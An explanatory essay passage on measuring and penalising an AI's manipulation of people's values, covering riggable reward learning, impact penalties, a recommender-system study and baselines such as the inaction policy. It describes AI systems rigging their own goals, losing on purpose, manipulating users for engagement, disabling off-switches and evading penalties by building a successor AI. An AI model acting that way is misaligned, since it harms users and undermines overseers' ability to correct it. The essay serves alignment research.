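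One response is to compare whole sequences of actions, as Jung and colleagues do when they treat several steps as one compound action. But an AI could compare only a small sample of these sequences, because even choosing from 100 adverts for ten showings gives 10²⁰ possibilities.

Outlier distance seems the right choice for judging an action that an AI has taken or is about to take. Capacity is more useful earlier, when people are deciding how much access to give an AI, because it detects an effective method of persuasion even if only one option contains it. Spread is the easiest to compute and reflects the size of the changes, but a rare large change and a common small one can produce the same spread. Mutual information is best suited to a system that makes the same kind of choice for many people, where *p(a)* can be how often it actually shows each advert. Even then, someone has to check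 separately that it isn't showing everybody the same advert.

### When the person's values become the AI's goal

So far V has been an effect on the viewer. In many designs the AI also learns its own goal from what people tell it, so if it can affect what they say, it can choose an easier goal for itself. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions that rule this out.

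The AI takes a fixed number of actions and receives an observation after each. The full record of actions and observations is a history *h*. A reward function R gives every complete history a score, and a learning process assigns each reward function a probability P(R | h) of being the right one, given the history. An environment μ determines how observations respond to actions. The AI does not know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior, a probability for each environment.

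A learning process is **uninfluenceable** if some rule P(R | μ) assigns reward functions to environments without reference to anything the AI does, and for every R and every complete history

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over environments. The AI's actions can then teach it which environment it is in, and they can do nothing else to the goal.

The weaker condition concerns averages. Write e(h) for the average of the reward functions, each weighted by its probability after history *h*. A process is **unriggable** if, from any point *h′* that the AI has reached, the expected result

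Σ P(h | h′, π) × e(h)

is the same for every policy π, that is, for every rule the AI might use to choose its remaining actions. If an AI took the viewer's later weight on paperclips as its own goal, the expected weight would be 0.91 after one advert and 0.01 after the others, so the process would be riggable. Unriggability amounts to zero spread in the average goal, at every stage of the interaction.

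Armstrong and colleagues illustrate both conditions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier goal and earns a reward of 10, compared with 1 for medicine. Whether the process is sound depends on what the parents would say.

- If they are certain to agree, and the child doesn't know on what, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
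- If each parent is equally likely to say either thing, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but influenceable. The chance of hearing "banker" is one half whoever the child asks. But where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", no fact about the world settles which career is right, because the answer depends on whom the child asks.
- If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child picks a career by picking a parent, and learns nothing.

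Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the converse holds only in a limited sense. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same averages, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. The counterpart can look strange. For the independent parents, it gives the environment in which both say "banker" a goal of one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. Since the averages match, the AI's best behaviour is the same under both processes, so replacing one with the other does not make a badly behaved AI behave any better.

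A chess example shows how badly an unriggable process can go. A coin toss decides whether the AI plays white or black, and the AI is supposed to try to win. Before the toss, it may press a switch that changes its goal from winning to losing but doesn't affect its colour. The chance of ending up with the goal "white wins" is one half whether or not it presses the switch, so the process is unriggable. The AI presses the switch anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

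All four readings fail in this case. If V is the goal that the AI ends up with, P(V | a) is identical for both actions, so spread, outlier distance, mutual information and capacity are all zero. The interference shows up only when the coin's result is held fixed. If it lands heads, the AI will try to win without the switch and to lose with it. An AI could reverse a person's values in the same way and still pass the test, if the average over everything it doesn't yet know came out the same for every action. So the test has to compare the actions separately for each way the world might be, which demands much more of the AI's predictions.

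Riggable processes can go wrong more drastically, since the AI may accept a loss by the standards of every goal it might learn. Suppose asking the mother loses the child one point whichever career turns out to be right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 point for becoming a doctor. Asking the father would have been better under either reward function alone. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an AI with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice, and that an AI with any riggable process does so under some relabelling of the goals.

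They also trained simple agents on a small grid containing the parents, a pile of money and a stethoscope, and treated the mother's answer as the correct one. One agent could already predict that she would say "banker" but still walked over to ask, so it scored 9.5 points instead of a possible 9.9. Another could predict that both parents would say "doctor", and it avoided them and went straight for the money. It valued the money at 4.9 points because its goal was still officially undecided, but it scored −0.1 by the correct goal. When the parents' answers were independent, the agent asked the father because he was nearer. Its expected score was 5.2 points, but it earned 2.45 by the mother's answer.

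They solve this by defining the goal as what would have happened under a set policy. For example, an AI told to follow the instructions that someone will put in an envelope in an hour has a reason to write them itself. It loses that reason if it is told to follow the instructions that someone would have put there if nobody had switched it on. The drawback is that if people can modify the process while the AI is running, the process will almost certainly be riggable. Anyone who wants the AI to follow when she changes her mind has to accept that the goal will depend to some extent on what the AI does, so ruling out all such dependence is too strict for many of the assistants people would want.

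### Varying the starting values instead

All of these formulas hold the person fixed and vary the AI's action. One can instead vary what the person wants. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, suggested thinking of manipulation as steering that works whatever the person originally wanted. If he asks an AI to help him choose shoes, and would end up with blue ones no matter which shoes he had preferred, the AI is probably manipulating him. An AI that was not manipulating him would inform him and let him choose according to his preferences.

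P(V | a, v₀) is the prediction of what the person will come to value, V, if she starts with values v₀ and the AI does *a*. The sensitivity test fixes v₀ and varies *a*, and a large change in the prediction is suspicious. The reverse test fixes *a* and varies v₀, and a prediction that stays the same is suspicious. Turner's version is about what the person does, but it applies equally to what she comes to value.

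A commenter objected that the test relies on people's ability to imagine having had other preferences, and that an AI could manipulate this ability too. Turner replied that he was describing his best current way of thinking about manipulation, not a definition that would hold up against a powerful AI trying to get around it.

In 2021 he published a formula for a related idea, which he had worked out in the summer of 2020. The formula measures how far a person can change an AI's policy, and so one aspect of corrigibility, an AI's openness to correction:

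max over p(π_H) of I(π_H; π_AI at a later time)

Here π_H is the human's way of behaving, π_AI is the AI's policy, and the calculation takes the current situation and the AI's current policy as given. This is again channel capacity, but from the human to the AI, so a high value is good. The maximum covers only ways of behaving that the human could think of. In Turner's toy example, a human and an AI decide whether to paint a room red or blue, and the human can reprogram the AI at a terminal. Disabling the terminal at the start reduces the AI's score to its minimum. Manipulation also lowers the score, because with some probability it settles the colour and cancels the correction whatever the human does. Persuasion doesn't lower it, because the human could have chosen to ignore the argument.

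Turner presented this as an interesting measurement and warned that having a capable AI maximise it would be unsafe. An AI that always does the opposite of what the human programs it to do gets a high score, because its policy still depends on hers. So does an AI that kills the human just before carrying out her correction. Another commenter noted that the toy example has manipulation written into its rules, and that a real application would allow anything the designers forgot to label as manipulation.

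Research on human empowerment also measures capacity in this direction, from the person's actions to the future state of the world. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) defines the capacity over a window of time and treats the robot's behaviour as part of the environment. The capacity can then be compared with log₂ N, the number of bits needed to single out one of N equally likely goals.

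The two directions can give opposite results. Suppose a shoe shop's AI has 100 adverts, and every one of them leaves every customer with a weight of 0.91 on blue shoes, whether she started at 0.01 or 0.5. For any customer, the mean across adverts is 0.91 and each advert is exactly at the mean. Spread, outlier distance, mutual information and capacity are all zero, so the sensitivity test passes whichever advert the AI picks. The reverse test flags it because the customer's original taste has no effect on her final one. The sensitivity test misses this because it relies on some rejected options leaving her taste unchanged, and none of these adverts would.

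Conversely, the sensitivity test can flag an option that the reverse test passes. Armstrong's billionaire, who wants to learn about charity, might have 100 courses to choose from, only one of which teaches him enough to form firm commitments. That course leaves him devoted to animals if he began with a soft spot for them, and to his home town if he began with a soft spot for it. The self who took it is an outlier among selves who are still undecided, so the sensitivity test flags the course. The reverse test passes it because his commitments follow from what he already cared about.

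## Using the comparison as a training penalty

The most direct use for a measure like outlier distance is to make the AI pay for it. AI researchers already do something similar to keep robots from wrecking a room while they work in it. The technique, impact regularization, subtracts from an AI's reward a penalty for changing the world relative to a baseline. A baseline is an imagined alternative, such as the null action, in which the AI does nothing. Each action *a* then gets the score

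r(a) − λ × d(a)

where r(a) is the reward for the task, d(a) is the distance between what happens under the action and what happens under the baseline, and λ (lambda) is a weight that the designers choose. At λ = 0 the AI ignores its side effects, and as λ grows it sticks more closely to the baseline.

Subtracting spread or channel capacity would not change the ranking of the options, because both are the same for every option in a given situation. At most, the penalty would give the AI a reason to avoid situations where it has a lot of influence.

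### Vases, eggs and boxes

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues explain the formula with a vase and an omelette. A robot crossing a room should walk round a vase, but a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. A strict rule against irreversible acts would forbid the omelette however much anyone wanted it. A penalty allows the omelette because its large reward outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs. The penalty still protects the vase, because walking through it would save only a few seconds, which is not enough to outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

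Their own measure of distance, relative reachability, counts the states of the world that the agent has made harder or impossible to get to:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max( R(s′; s) − R(s₁; s), 0 )

The sum runs over all |S| possible states *s*. The current state is s₁ and the baseline state is s′. R(x; s) is 1 if *x* is the same state as *s*, 0 if the agent can never reach *s* from *x*, and between 0 and 1 if reaching *s* takes time.

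In one test, an agent on a small grid had to push a box out of its way. The shortest route left the box permanently stuck in a corner, while a slightly longer one pushed it sideways, where the agent could still move it back. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent could restore the baseline state exactly, was at its maximum for both routes, so the agent took the shorter one. With relative reachability, the agent took the longer route, because a box stuck in a corner makes many more states unreachable.

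The researchers tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty and kept the one that did best on a measure of true performance that the agent never saw. They therefore chose the weight already knowing which behaviour was right.

Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, and the penalty measures how much an action changes its ability to achieve them:

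d(a) = Σ | Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅) | / Σ Qᵢ(∅)

Qᵢ(a) is the most the agent can expect to score on auxiliary goal *i* after action *a*, ∅ is the null action, and both sums run over the auxiliary goals. The goals can be randomly generated. In a grid world with a crate, five such goals were enough to keep the agent from pushing the crate into a corner. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, because disabling its off-switch makes an agent better able to achieve almost any goal.

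When the penalty weight λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task. Reaching the target square earned 1 point and ended the run, after which the agent could pursue no auxiliary goal. The penalty for finishing was therefore exactly λ, and the net reward was 1 − λ.

Both methods are now of historical interest. They were tested in toy worlds, and the exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impractical in anything larger. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, judged the early results promising but found that important problems remained unsolved. The general formula is still in use, and its distance does not have to be about boxes.

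### From a room to a person

To penalize an AI's influence on a person, we can define d(a) as the distance between the values she would hold after action a and those she would hold under the baseline.

Reachability is not a good guide to damage when an AI changes a person's values. Nobody can unbreak a vase, but an AI that can talk someone into loving paperclips may also be able to talk her out of it. If so, the AI can still reach every earlier state, and a penalty on irreversible changes alone would be zero. The penalty therefore has to measure the change itself. It also has to rely on predictions, because nobody can observe a person's values directly, as they could a broken vase.

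A deeper problem is that manipulating a person can itself produce a large reward. The agent with the box could finish its task without harm by taking a few extra steps. The robot cook may break eggs because its designers attached a large reward to the omelette, which shows that they intended the effect. But Bob's ratings rose after the AI had converted him, and models trained on user approval learned to manipulate users to get it. A rule that permits breaking eggs because the reward is large therefore also permits this manipulation.

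### One weight for two kinds of influence

Suppose an assistant has three options. Honest advice earns a reward of 1 and shifts the user's values by 0.3. Manipulation earns 5 and shifts them by 0.9. Silence, the baseline, earns 0 and doesn't shift them. Subtracting λ times the shift from the reward gives scores of 1 − 0.3λ for advice, 5 − 0.9λ for manipulation and 0 for silence.

| λ | Honest advice | Manipulation | Silence | The AI's choice |
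|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0 | manipulation |
| 2 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0 | manipulation |
| 4 | −0.2 | 1.4 | 0 | manipulation |
| 6 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0 | silence |
| 8 | −1.4 | −2.2 | 0 | silence |

No penalty weight λ makes the AI give honest advice. Advice scores below silence once λ exceeds about 3.3 (1/0.3), but manipulation does so only above about 5.6 (5/0.9). At λ = 4, for example, the AI still manipulates, and advice ranks last. Advice scores higher than manipulation once λ exceeds about 6.7, but by then silence scores higher than both.

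The result depends on how much reward each option earns per unit of shift. Write r and d for an option's reward and shift, with subscript A for advice and M for manipulation. Advice beats silence only if λ is below r_A/d_A. If manipulation has both the larger reward and the larger shift, advice beats it only if λ is above (r_M − r_A)/(d_M − d_A). Some weight satisfies both conditions exactly when

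r_A/d_A > r_M/d_M

In the example, advice earns 3.3 per unit and manipulation earns 5.6. If manipulation had earned only 2 points, any weight between about 1.7 and 3.3 would have produced advice. So the penalty can stop manipulation that changes a person a great deal for little gain. It works poorly against efficient manipulation, which an AI that searches many options for the best score is likely to find.

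Tuning the weight carefully does not help either. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough. With these three options, the assistant would stay silent until the weight fell to about 5.6, and its first action would then be to manipulate. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust the weight while the system runs, raising it after harmful outcomes and lowering it after safe ones. Here, that would leave the assistant alternating between silence and manipulation.

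A penalty that grows faster than the shift can lead the AI to give advice instead of manipulating. If the designers square the shifts, the penalty is 0.09λ for advice and 0.81λ for manipulation, and the AI gives advice at any weight λ between about 5.6 and 11.1. But the penalty depends only on the size of the shift, so a sound argument that shifts someone's values by 0.9 gets the same penalty as the manipulation. The AI can also manipulate in three steps of 0.3. If the designers compare each step only with doing nothing at that step, the total penalty is 0.27λ instead of 0.81λ, and the AI manipulates at every weight below about 18.5.

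If the designers could already tell advice from manipulation, they could solve the problem by giving the penalty a low weight for advice and a high one for manipulation, but they wanted to use the penalty to make that distinction.

### A recommender that pays for changing its users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a recommender system with a penalty of this kind. Recommender systems choose the items in a user's feed, usually to maximise engagement. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, so a system that plans ahead can increase engagement by changing what its users like.

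The study used simulated users and represented their tastes and the items as directions on a circle. A user engaged most with items that pointed the same way as her tastes. Most users' tastes started near 130°. At each step a user saw a feed, picked an item and updated her tastes, tending towards ones she expected future feeds to satisfy. She expected those feeds to contain more of whatever was most common in the current one, so the recommender could shift her tastes by changing the mix of items.

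The recommender could also increase engagement by shifting users' tastes. Users chose less randomly when their tastes were near 80°, and less randomly still near 270°, which made them easier to engage. With random feeds, users drifted mostly towards 80°. A recommender trained to maximise long-run engagement instead moved them to the other side of the circle, where their tastes clustered. Training a recommender only on the next choice made this effect weaker but did not prevent it.

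A real company can see what its users click on but not their tastes. The researchers therefore trained a small neural network on feeds and choices alone, using 7,500 of 10,000 recorded ten-step sequences. To infer tastes from choices, they assumed a rule for how tastes produce choices. On the remaining sequences, the network predicted a user's next tastes almost as well as a calculation that used the simulation's true rules, and it still did well when the assumed rule was somewhat wrong. It did somewhat worse at the prediction the penalty needs, which is what a given user would have come to like under a different recommender.

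**The penalty.** The researchers did not try to define bad shifts. They listed two that they considered reasonably safe and penalized departures from them. In one, the user keeps her initial tastes. In the other, she develops the tastes she would have had with random feeds, which stand in for having no recommender at all. The distance from each is

D = Σ ( u · x − u_safe · x )

where the sum runs over time steps, *x* is the item the user picked, *u* is her actual taste, u_safe is her taste under the safe alternative, and the dot product measures engagement. (The study takes the average over everything uncertain.) D is large if the user enjoys items that she would not have enjoyed had her tastes developed safely.

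Subtracting both penalties from engagement and collecting terms gives a weighted sum of three ratings of the same items. The ratings come from the user as she has become, as she was at the start, and as random feeds would have made her. The experiment weighted the three ratings equally. The result is close to the vote among future selves that Christiano and colleagues proposed, but it adds one past self and leaves out most of the future selves.

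**The results.** The table gives total scores averaged over 1,000 simulated runs, with training on the simulated users themselves.

| Recommender | Rated by actual tastes | Rated by initial tastes | Rated by random-feed tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next choice only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
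| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-run recommender got the most engagement by showing people things their former selves would not have cared about. With the penalty, engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28 and the sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05. The drop in engagement is about 30%, which a company that sells advertising would notice, though the study calls it slight.

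The penalized recommender was trained to maximise the sum, so the rise in the sum shows that the training worked, but not necessarily that users were better off. The plots of users' tastes are more convincing. Under the penalized long-run recommender, tastes stayed much closer to where they had started and to where random feeds would have taken them.

In the last row of the table, the items scored 6.21 by the users' initial tastes and only 5.28 by their actual ones, so the "distance" from the initial tastes was negative, which earned the recommender a bonus. It was serving users' earlier tastes slightly better than their current ones. Carroll and colleagues warn that a system that blindly followed the first safe alternative would try to keep people's tastes fixed, and these numbers suggest a tendency in that direction.

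In practice, a company would have to train and test the recommender on the network's predictions, since experimenting on real users with an unsafe system is risky. The penalized recommender trained this way scored 15.52 by the simulation's true rules, against 3.36 without the penalty. The network's estimates, 15.15 and 7.17, ranked the two correctly, but its estimate for the manipulative recommender was more than twice the true score. Someone using those estimates to judge the safety of a single system, without a comparison, could easily have been too lenient.

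Real users' preferences also change because they learn about the world, and the researchers chose a setting that rewards manipulation. They use "preferences" to mean the tastes behind immediate choices rather than what a person ultimately cares about. No item in the simulation teaches a user anything, as honest advice would, so the experiment could not show whether the penalty spares good influence while it suppresses bad. It shows that a penalty can restrain a recommender when all of its influence is suspect, which is easier than separating good influence from bad.

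Later research has not solved this problem. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues still listed heavy penalties on influence as a possible way to remove an AI's incentive to influence people. With the three options above, a heavy enough penalty makes the AI stay silent. A year later, Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what it means to align an AI with someone whose preferences it can change. Each definition could either fail to prevent undesirable influence or make the AI too cautious to be practical. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) relies on users to defend themselves, modelling people who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose so that their opinions can drift back to where they were.

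### Byrnes's objection and Harms's reply

Byrnes considers impact penalties in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. The hope is that changing a person's goals has unusually large consequences, so an AI that keeps its impact small would leave those goals alone. He objects that good counsel also changes people's goals, with consequences just as large, so the penalty can't distinguish it from manipulation. The three-option example supports his objection.

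He rejects attainable utility preservation for a different reason: it relies on the idea of a will without causes. Suppose designers used it to protect a viewer's ability to achieve various goals. After an AI's advert made her value paperclips, she could still achieve everything she could before, if she tried. But the AI would have determined what she would try to do, and the penalty would not measure that.

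Max Harms gives the best reply to the main objection. His own proposal compares a person's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing, and its penalty covers only what people want for its own sake. The AI therefore isn't penalized for sharing news that changes someone's plans, such as telling them a store is closed.

This spares some advice from the penalty. If the assistant's advice changes only the user's plans, its measured shift falls from 0.3 to 0, and it scores 1 at every weight λ. Manipulation scores less than 1 when λ is above about 4.4, so the AI then advises. Even if the measurement still attributes some shift to the advice, some weight will make the AI advise as long as that shift is below 0.18, because advice then earns more per unit of shift than manipulation does.

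Byrnes still doesn't think the penalty will help him. His ideas for giving goals to a brain-like AI work only for goals that are either simple and concrete or closely tied to people's feelings. The difference between what someone ultimately wants and what she wants as a means is neither. He declined to say whether language models would have the same trouble, so his second objection applies only to the kind of AI he studies. Other designers would still have to infer a person's values from her behaviour, which the 2022 study did not attempt.

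Harms calls the penalty a stopgap. He accepts that it would discourage an AI from discussing the history of philosophy with someone even if she would, on reflection, have welcomed how the discussion changed her values. It also doesn't penalize deception that leaves a person's values unchanged, such as a lie about what a button does.

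## What the person's values are compared with

Measuring how far an AI has changed a person's values requires a second set of values for comparison. Harms uses the values the person would have had if the AI had done nothing. At least five other baselines are possible, and they can give very different results for the same case.

Suppose a woman asks an AI to teach her moral philosophy for a year. How much she cares about strangers, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.30 today, and the lessons would raise it to 0.60. The table uses invented figures to show how much the lessons would have changed her relative to each baseline.

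| Baseline | Her concern for strangers after a year | Measured shift |
|---|---|---|
| Her values today | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The AI never acts (she reads a few books anyway) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| The AI skips a single lesson | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| The average over the courses it rejected | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| An ordinary philosophy course | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| What she would conclude after ideal reflection | 0.70 | 0.10, in the other direction |

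The difference between her later values and her values today is thirty times the difference that skipping a lesson would make. Compared with the values she would reach through ideal reflection, the lessons changed her too little.

### Her values today

The simplest baseline is v₀, the person's values before the AI acts, which makes the shift | v(a) − v₀ |. Only this baseline describes someone who already exists. The AI still has to infer her values and predict how its action would change them, but it doesn't also have to predict her values in a future that won't happen.

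But people also change without any help from an AI. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a simple sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent has a separate task, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the sushi. If the agent is penalised when the starting state becomes unreachable, it takes the dish off the belt, because the customer would otherwise eat the sushi and make that state unreachable. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

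A student whose religious faith would fade at university without any influence from her AI is in the same position as the customer. If the AI is penalized for every departure from her present values, it has a reason to prevent this change by steering her away from doubting friends and putting the best defences of her religion at the top of her reading list.

An AI can also score everything that happens by the values the person held at the start. Carroll and colleagues show that this can trap people in those values. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, and he later happens to lose interest, the AI's best policy is to convert him back. Measuring his values again from time to time may not help, since a trapped Bob will ask to stay as he is.

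A second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows the opposite problem. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and rates every further step at −10, but the AI keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have approved. Here an AI that serves someone's initial values drives him away from them. A distance penalty would at least have counted the change in Derek's values.

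Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, doubt that there is a fixed v₀ to measure. They review decades of research suggesting that people partly construct their preferences when asked about them. For example, people are more willing to accept a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the odds are identical. This evidence is stronger for passing wants than for what people ultimately care about, which Kanwal and Tran describe as relatively persistent. But they also report that making a choice changes people's preferences most often when those preferences start out weak or uncertain. If values work the same way, v₀ is least reliable on questions a person hasn't thought about, where a manipulator would have the most room to influence them.

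### The AI never acting

The AI can instead predict what the person would come to value if it did nothing from start to finish. Doing nothing throughout is called the null policy, or inaction policy, written π₀. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, a policy influences someone if it changes the probabilities of the different ways her evaluations might develop, compared with inaction. The student loses her faith in both futures, so the AI has no reason to prevent it.

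*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) explains that this baseline represents what happens by default, rather than a good outcome, so that the AI is not held responsible for events it did not cause. The paper leaves how to choose the default to future work.

In 2024 Harms put this baseline into a formula for manipulation. It was part of his proposal to give AI a single goal, corrigibility. For a policy π and a person with values V,

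manipulation(π) = (1 + max(0, −empowerment(π))) / sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)) − 1

The function sim compares two predictions of the person's values. It equals 1 if they are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. One suggested version is e^(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Empowerment here means the change, relative to the null policy, in the person's power to get what she values through her own actions, rather than channel capacity. A policy that changes neither her values nor her power scores 1/1 − 1 = 0. If the similarity falls to one half and her power is unchanged, the score is 1. If she also loses one unit of power, the score is 3.

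The AI would then choose the policy with the highest value of

corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀))

When Harms published the measure, he admitted that it was crude. It would discourage even talk about the history of philosophy, and it might lead the AI to brainwash the person into unlearning whatever it had taught her.

Krakovna and colleagues had found this second problem in a toy environment and called it offsetting. A vase is about to fall off the end of a conveyor belt, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent lifts the vase off, collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt.

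Suppose a man asks an AI to help him care about his estranged brother again. The AI earns 5 points when he first rings his brother, and it loses half a point for every month in which his feelings differ from what they would have been without the AI. If it leaves the brothers reconciled for two years, it loses 12 points. If it turns him against his brother again after one month, it loses only half a point.

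Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), suggests in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that the agent be rewarded for as long as the task remains done. In this example, the AI would receive a reward every month that the brothers were on good terms. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects, and that an agent that keeps receiving rewards has a reason to resist being switched off. Another problem arises when the task is to change someone's values, because the AI would be rewarded for keeping the man fond of his brother even if he later had good reason to break with him.

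The inaction baseline also brings back a weaker form of interference. Suppose an AI does a woman's tax return, and she spends the free evening at a public lecture that makes her care much more about strangers. Under the null policy she would have spent the evening on her taxes, so the change in her values counts as the AI's influence, even though she chose to go and the AI had no part in the lecture. An AI that foresees this has a reason to keep her at home or leave the tax return undone.

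**Defending someone against others.** A commenter on Harms's proposal pointed out that the AI could not protect the person from manipulation by anyone else, perhaps even if she asked it to. Suppose a cult recruiter has an 80% chance of converting her if the AI does nothing and a 10% chance if the AI helps her avoid him. With the exponential version of sim, the similarity between the two predictions is about 0.32. The AI's score is empowerment times similarity, so the AI would protect her only if doing so more than tripled her empowerment.

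Harms agreed and thought the problem was worse, because the AI could not even let her use general-purpose tools, such as a fortress, to keep the recruiter out. In the extreme case, the AI might manipulate her itself, on behalf of the people who would have influenced her if it had done nothing.

The commenter also asked what would happen if the AI actually adopted the null policy. Harms had considered this. People would probably switch off an AI that did nothing and build another, and the new one might change their values. The first AI would then have an incentive to reproduce the changes that this imaginary successor would have made.

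### The AI pausing for one step

Harms replied by shortening the period of inaction. Suppose the AI contains a quantum coin that has a 1 in 10³⁰ chance each minute of freezing it for that minute. P(V | π₀) then becomes the AI's prediction of the person's values if the coin froze it now. Because the freeze is so short, this prediction is close to her current values when the AI isn't acting on her. The AI could then build her a fortress if she asked for one. Over the years, her values might move far from what they would have been if the AI had never acted, but in any given minute they would be about the same whether or not the AI froze.

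In research on side effects, this is called the stepwise inaction baseline. It keeps the AI's earlier actions as they were and replaces only the latest one with doing nothing. This baseline removes the incentive for offsetting, because the AI is penalized for each change only once, when it makes it. After the man has rung his brother, the reconciliation is part of the baseline, so turning him against his brother again would be a new change and would be penalized.

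This comparison can miss slow effects. Vika notes that if an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the broken vase is already part of the default outcome by the time it hits the ground. The paperclip advert takes five years to work, so comparing the viewer's values one minute after the advert shows no difference.

Looking further ahead does not help if the AI resumes after the freeze, as it does in Harms's version. An AI that planned to show the advert at noon would show it at 12:01 instead, and the viewer would love paperclips either way.

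Krakovna and colleagues get round this by imagining that the AI stays idle afterwards in both branches. The viewer's values five years after the AI shows the advert and then stays idle clearly differ from what they would be if it had been idle throughout. But the same calculation counts the fortress against the AI, because the woman keeps her values if the AI builds it and the recruiter converts her if it doesn't. It seems that the one-step pause can either allow the fortress or catch the advert, but not both.

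Imagining a long idle period also leaves the AI without a reason to prevent harm that its earlier actions set in motion. In an example from Vika, a self-driving car has to accelerate to reach its destination, and from then on doing nothing means rolling through a red light and hitting a pedestrian. The car receives a penalty for the predicted accident when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. After that, the accident is the default outcome, so braking would probably bring a second penalty.

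Something similar could happen with a person's values. Suppose an AI finds a lonely user some chess partners by signing him up to an online group, which it expects to radicalise him over the next year. The AI is penalised for that expected change when it signs him up. A month later, he is on course to be radicalised by default, so getting him out of the group would count as changing his values.

An AI can also avoid the penalty altogether by building a second AI to act for it. Armstrong's *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* shows that this defeats every impact measure that uses this baseline. Roughly, when the first AI pauses, the second carries on, so the comparison no longer isolates what the two are doing.

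In 2025 Harms told readers to discard his formalism except as a cautionary tale, because he had found an error in its definition of power, on which empowerment depends. The definition takes the value of one imagined outcome and subtracts the value of another. In the first, the person's action expresses values she doesn't hold, and the AI ought to follow the action. In the second, her action matches her values. An AI that can tell the two cases apart gets the highest score by obeying her in the first and wrecking everything in the second. Real people's actions mostly match their values, so in practice the AI would do the latter.

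Harms withdrew the comparison with the null policy along with everything else, although the newly discovered error was not in that comparison. He had already called the comparison obviously inadequate. He also took back two informal claims: that an almost corrigible AI would be fairly easy to correct in small steps, and that testing would keep revealing its remaining flaws. He still thinks corrigibility is the right goal. In his 2026 exchange with Byrnes, he again defended a comparison with inaction as a stopgap.

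### The average over rejected options

Outlier distance compares the person's values with *m*, the mean of their predicted values over all the options the AI considered. Changes that would happen anyway appear under every option and cancel out, so the student's loss of faith doesn't add to the distance if it would happen whatever the AI did. Using the mean also doesn't favour silence, as long as most of the options involve doing something. For example, if the woman asked for philosophy lessons, the AI compares courses with other courses.

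The average depends on which options the AI lists. Even with a sensible list, it may not match the values the person would have after any of the options. Suppose a young man asks for help deciding whether to become a monk or a soldier, and half of the AI's possible replies would leave his devotion to the religious life at 0 and half at 1. The mean is 0.5, and every reply is 0.5 away from it. The test therefore counts equally against every reply, including the advice he would have found most useful.

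Carroll and colleagues came close to this baseline in their 2022 study of recommender systems, when they compared users' preferences with those the same users would have developed under random feeds. Ideally, they would have used the preferences of an "omniscient" user, who could see and take in all the available content. Nobody has data on such users, so they settled for random feeds, which at least remove the influence of the recommender's aims. But random feeds also shifted preferences in the simulation, so a recommender that left its users' preferences unchanged would have counted as deviating from this baseline.

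### The usual way of carrying out the request

Someone who asks for philosophy lessons expects them to affect her roughly as much as such lessons usually do. A commenter on Harms's proposal suggested building this expectation into the test. The AI would look at the simple ways of carrying out an instruction, predict how much each would change the person's values, and avoid those with an unusually large influence. It would also avoid courses designed to ensure she never changed her mind. In a discussion under Vika's post, Turner had proposed a similar approach to side effects. A "dumber" policy would be trained to replace inaction as the baseline, so that the baseline would reflect what normally happens.

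This baseline handles the history of philosophy better than the others so far. An ordinary course would take the woman in the table to 0.50, so a course that takes her to 0.52 counts as very little influence. A baseline of ordinary talk may also avoid a problem with the inaction baseline. Lindner and colleagues observe that an agent can't work in surroundings that are highly sensitive to typical actions such as moving about, because every such action then differs greatly from doing nothing. Small details of a conversation may well affect what someone cares about years later, in which case an inaction baseline would count nearly all talk as influence.

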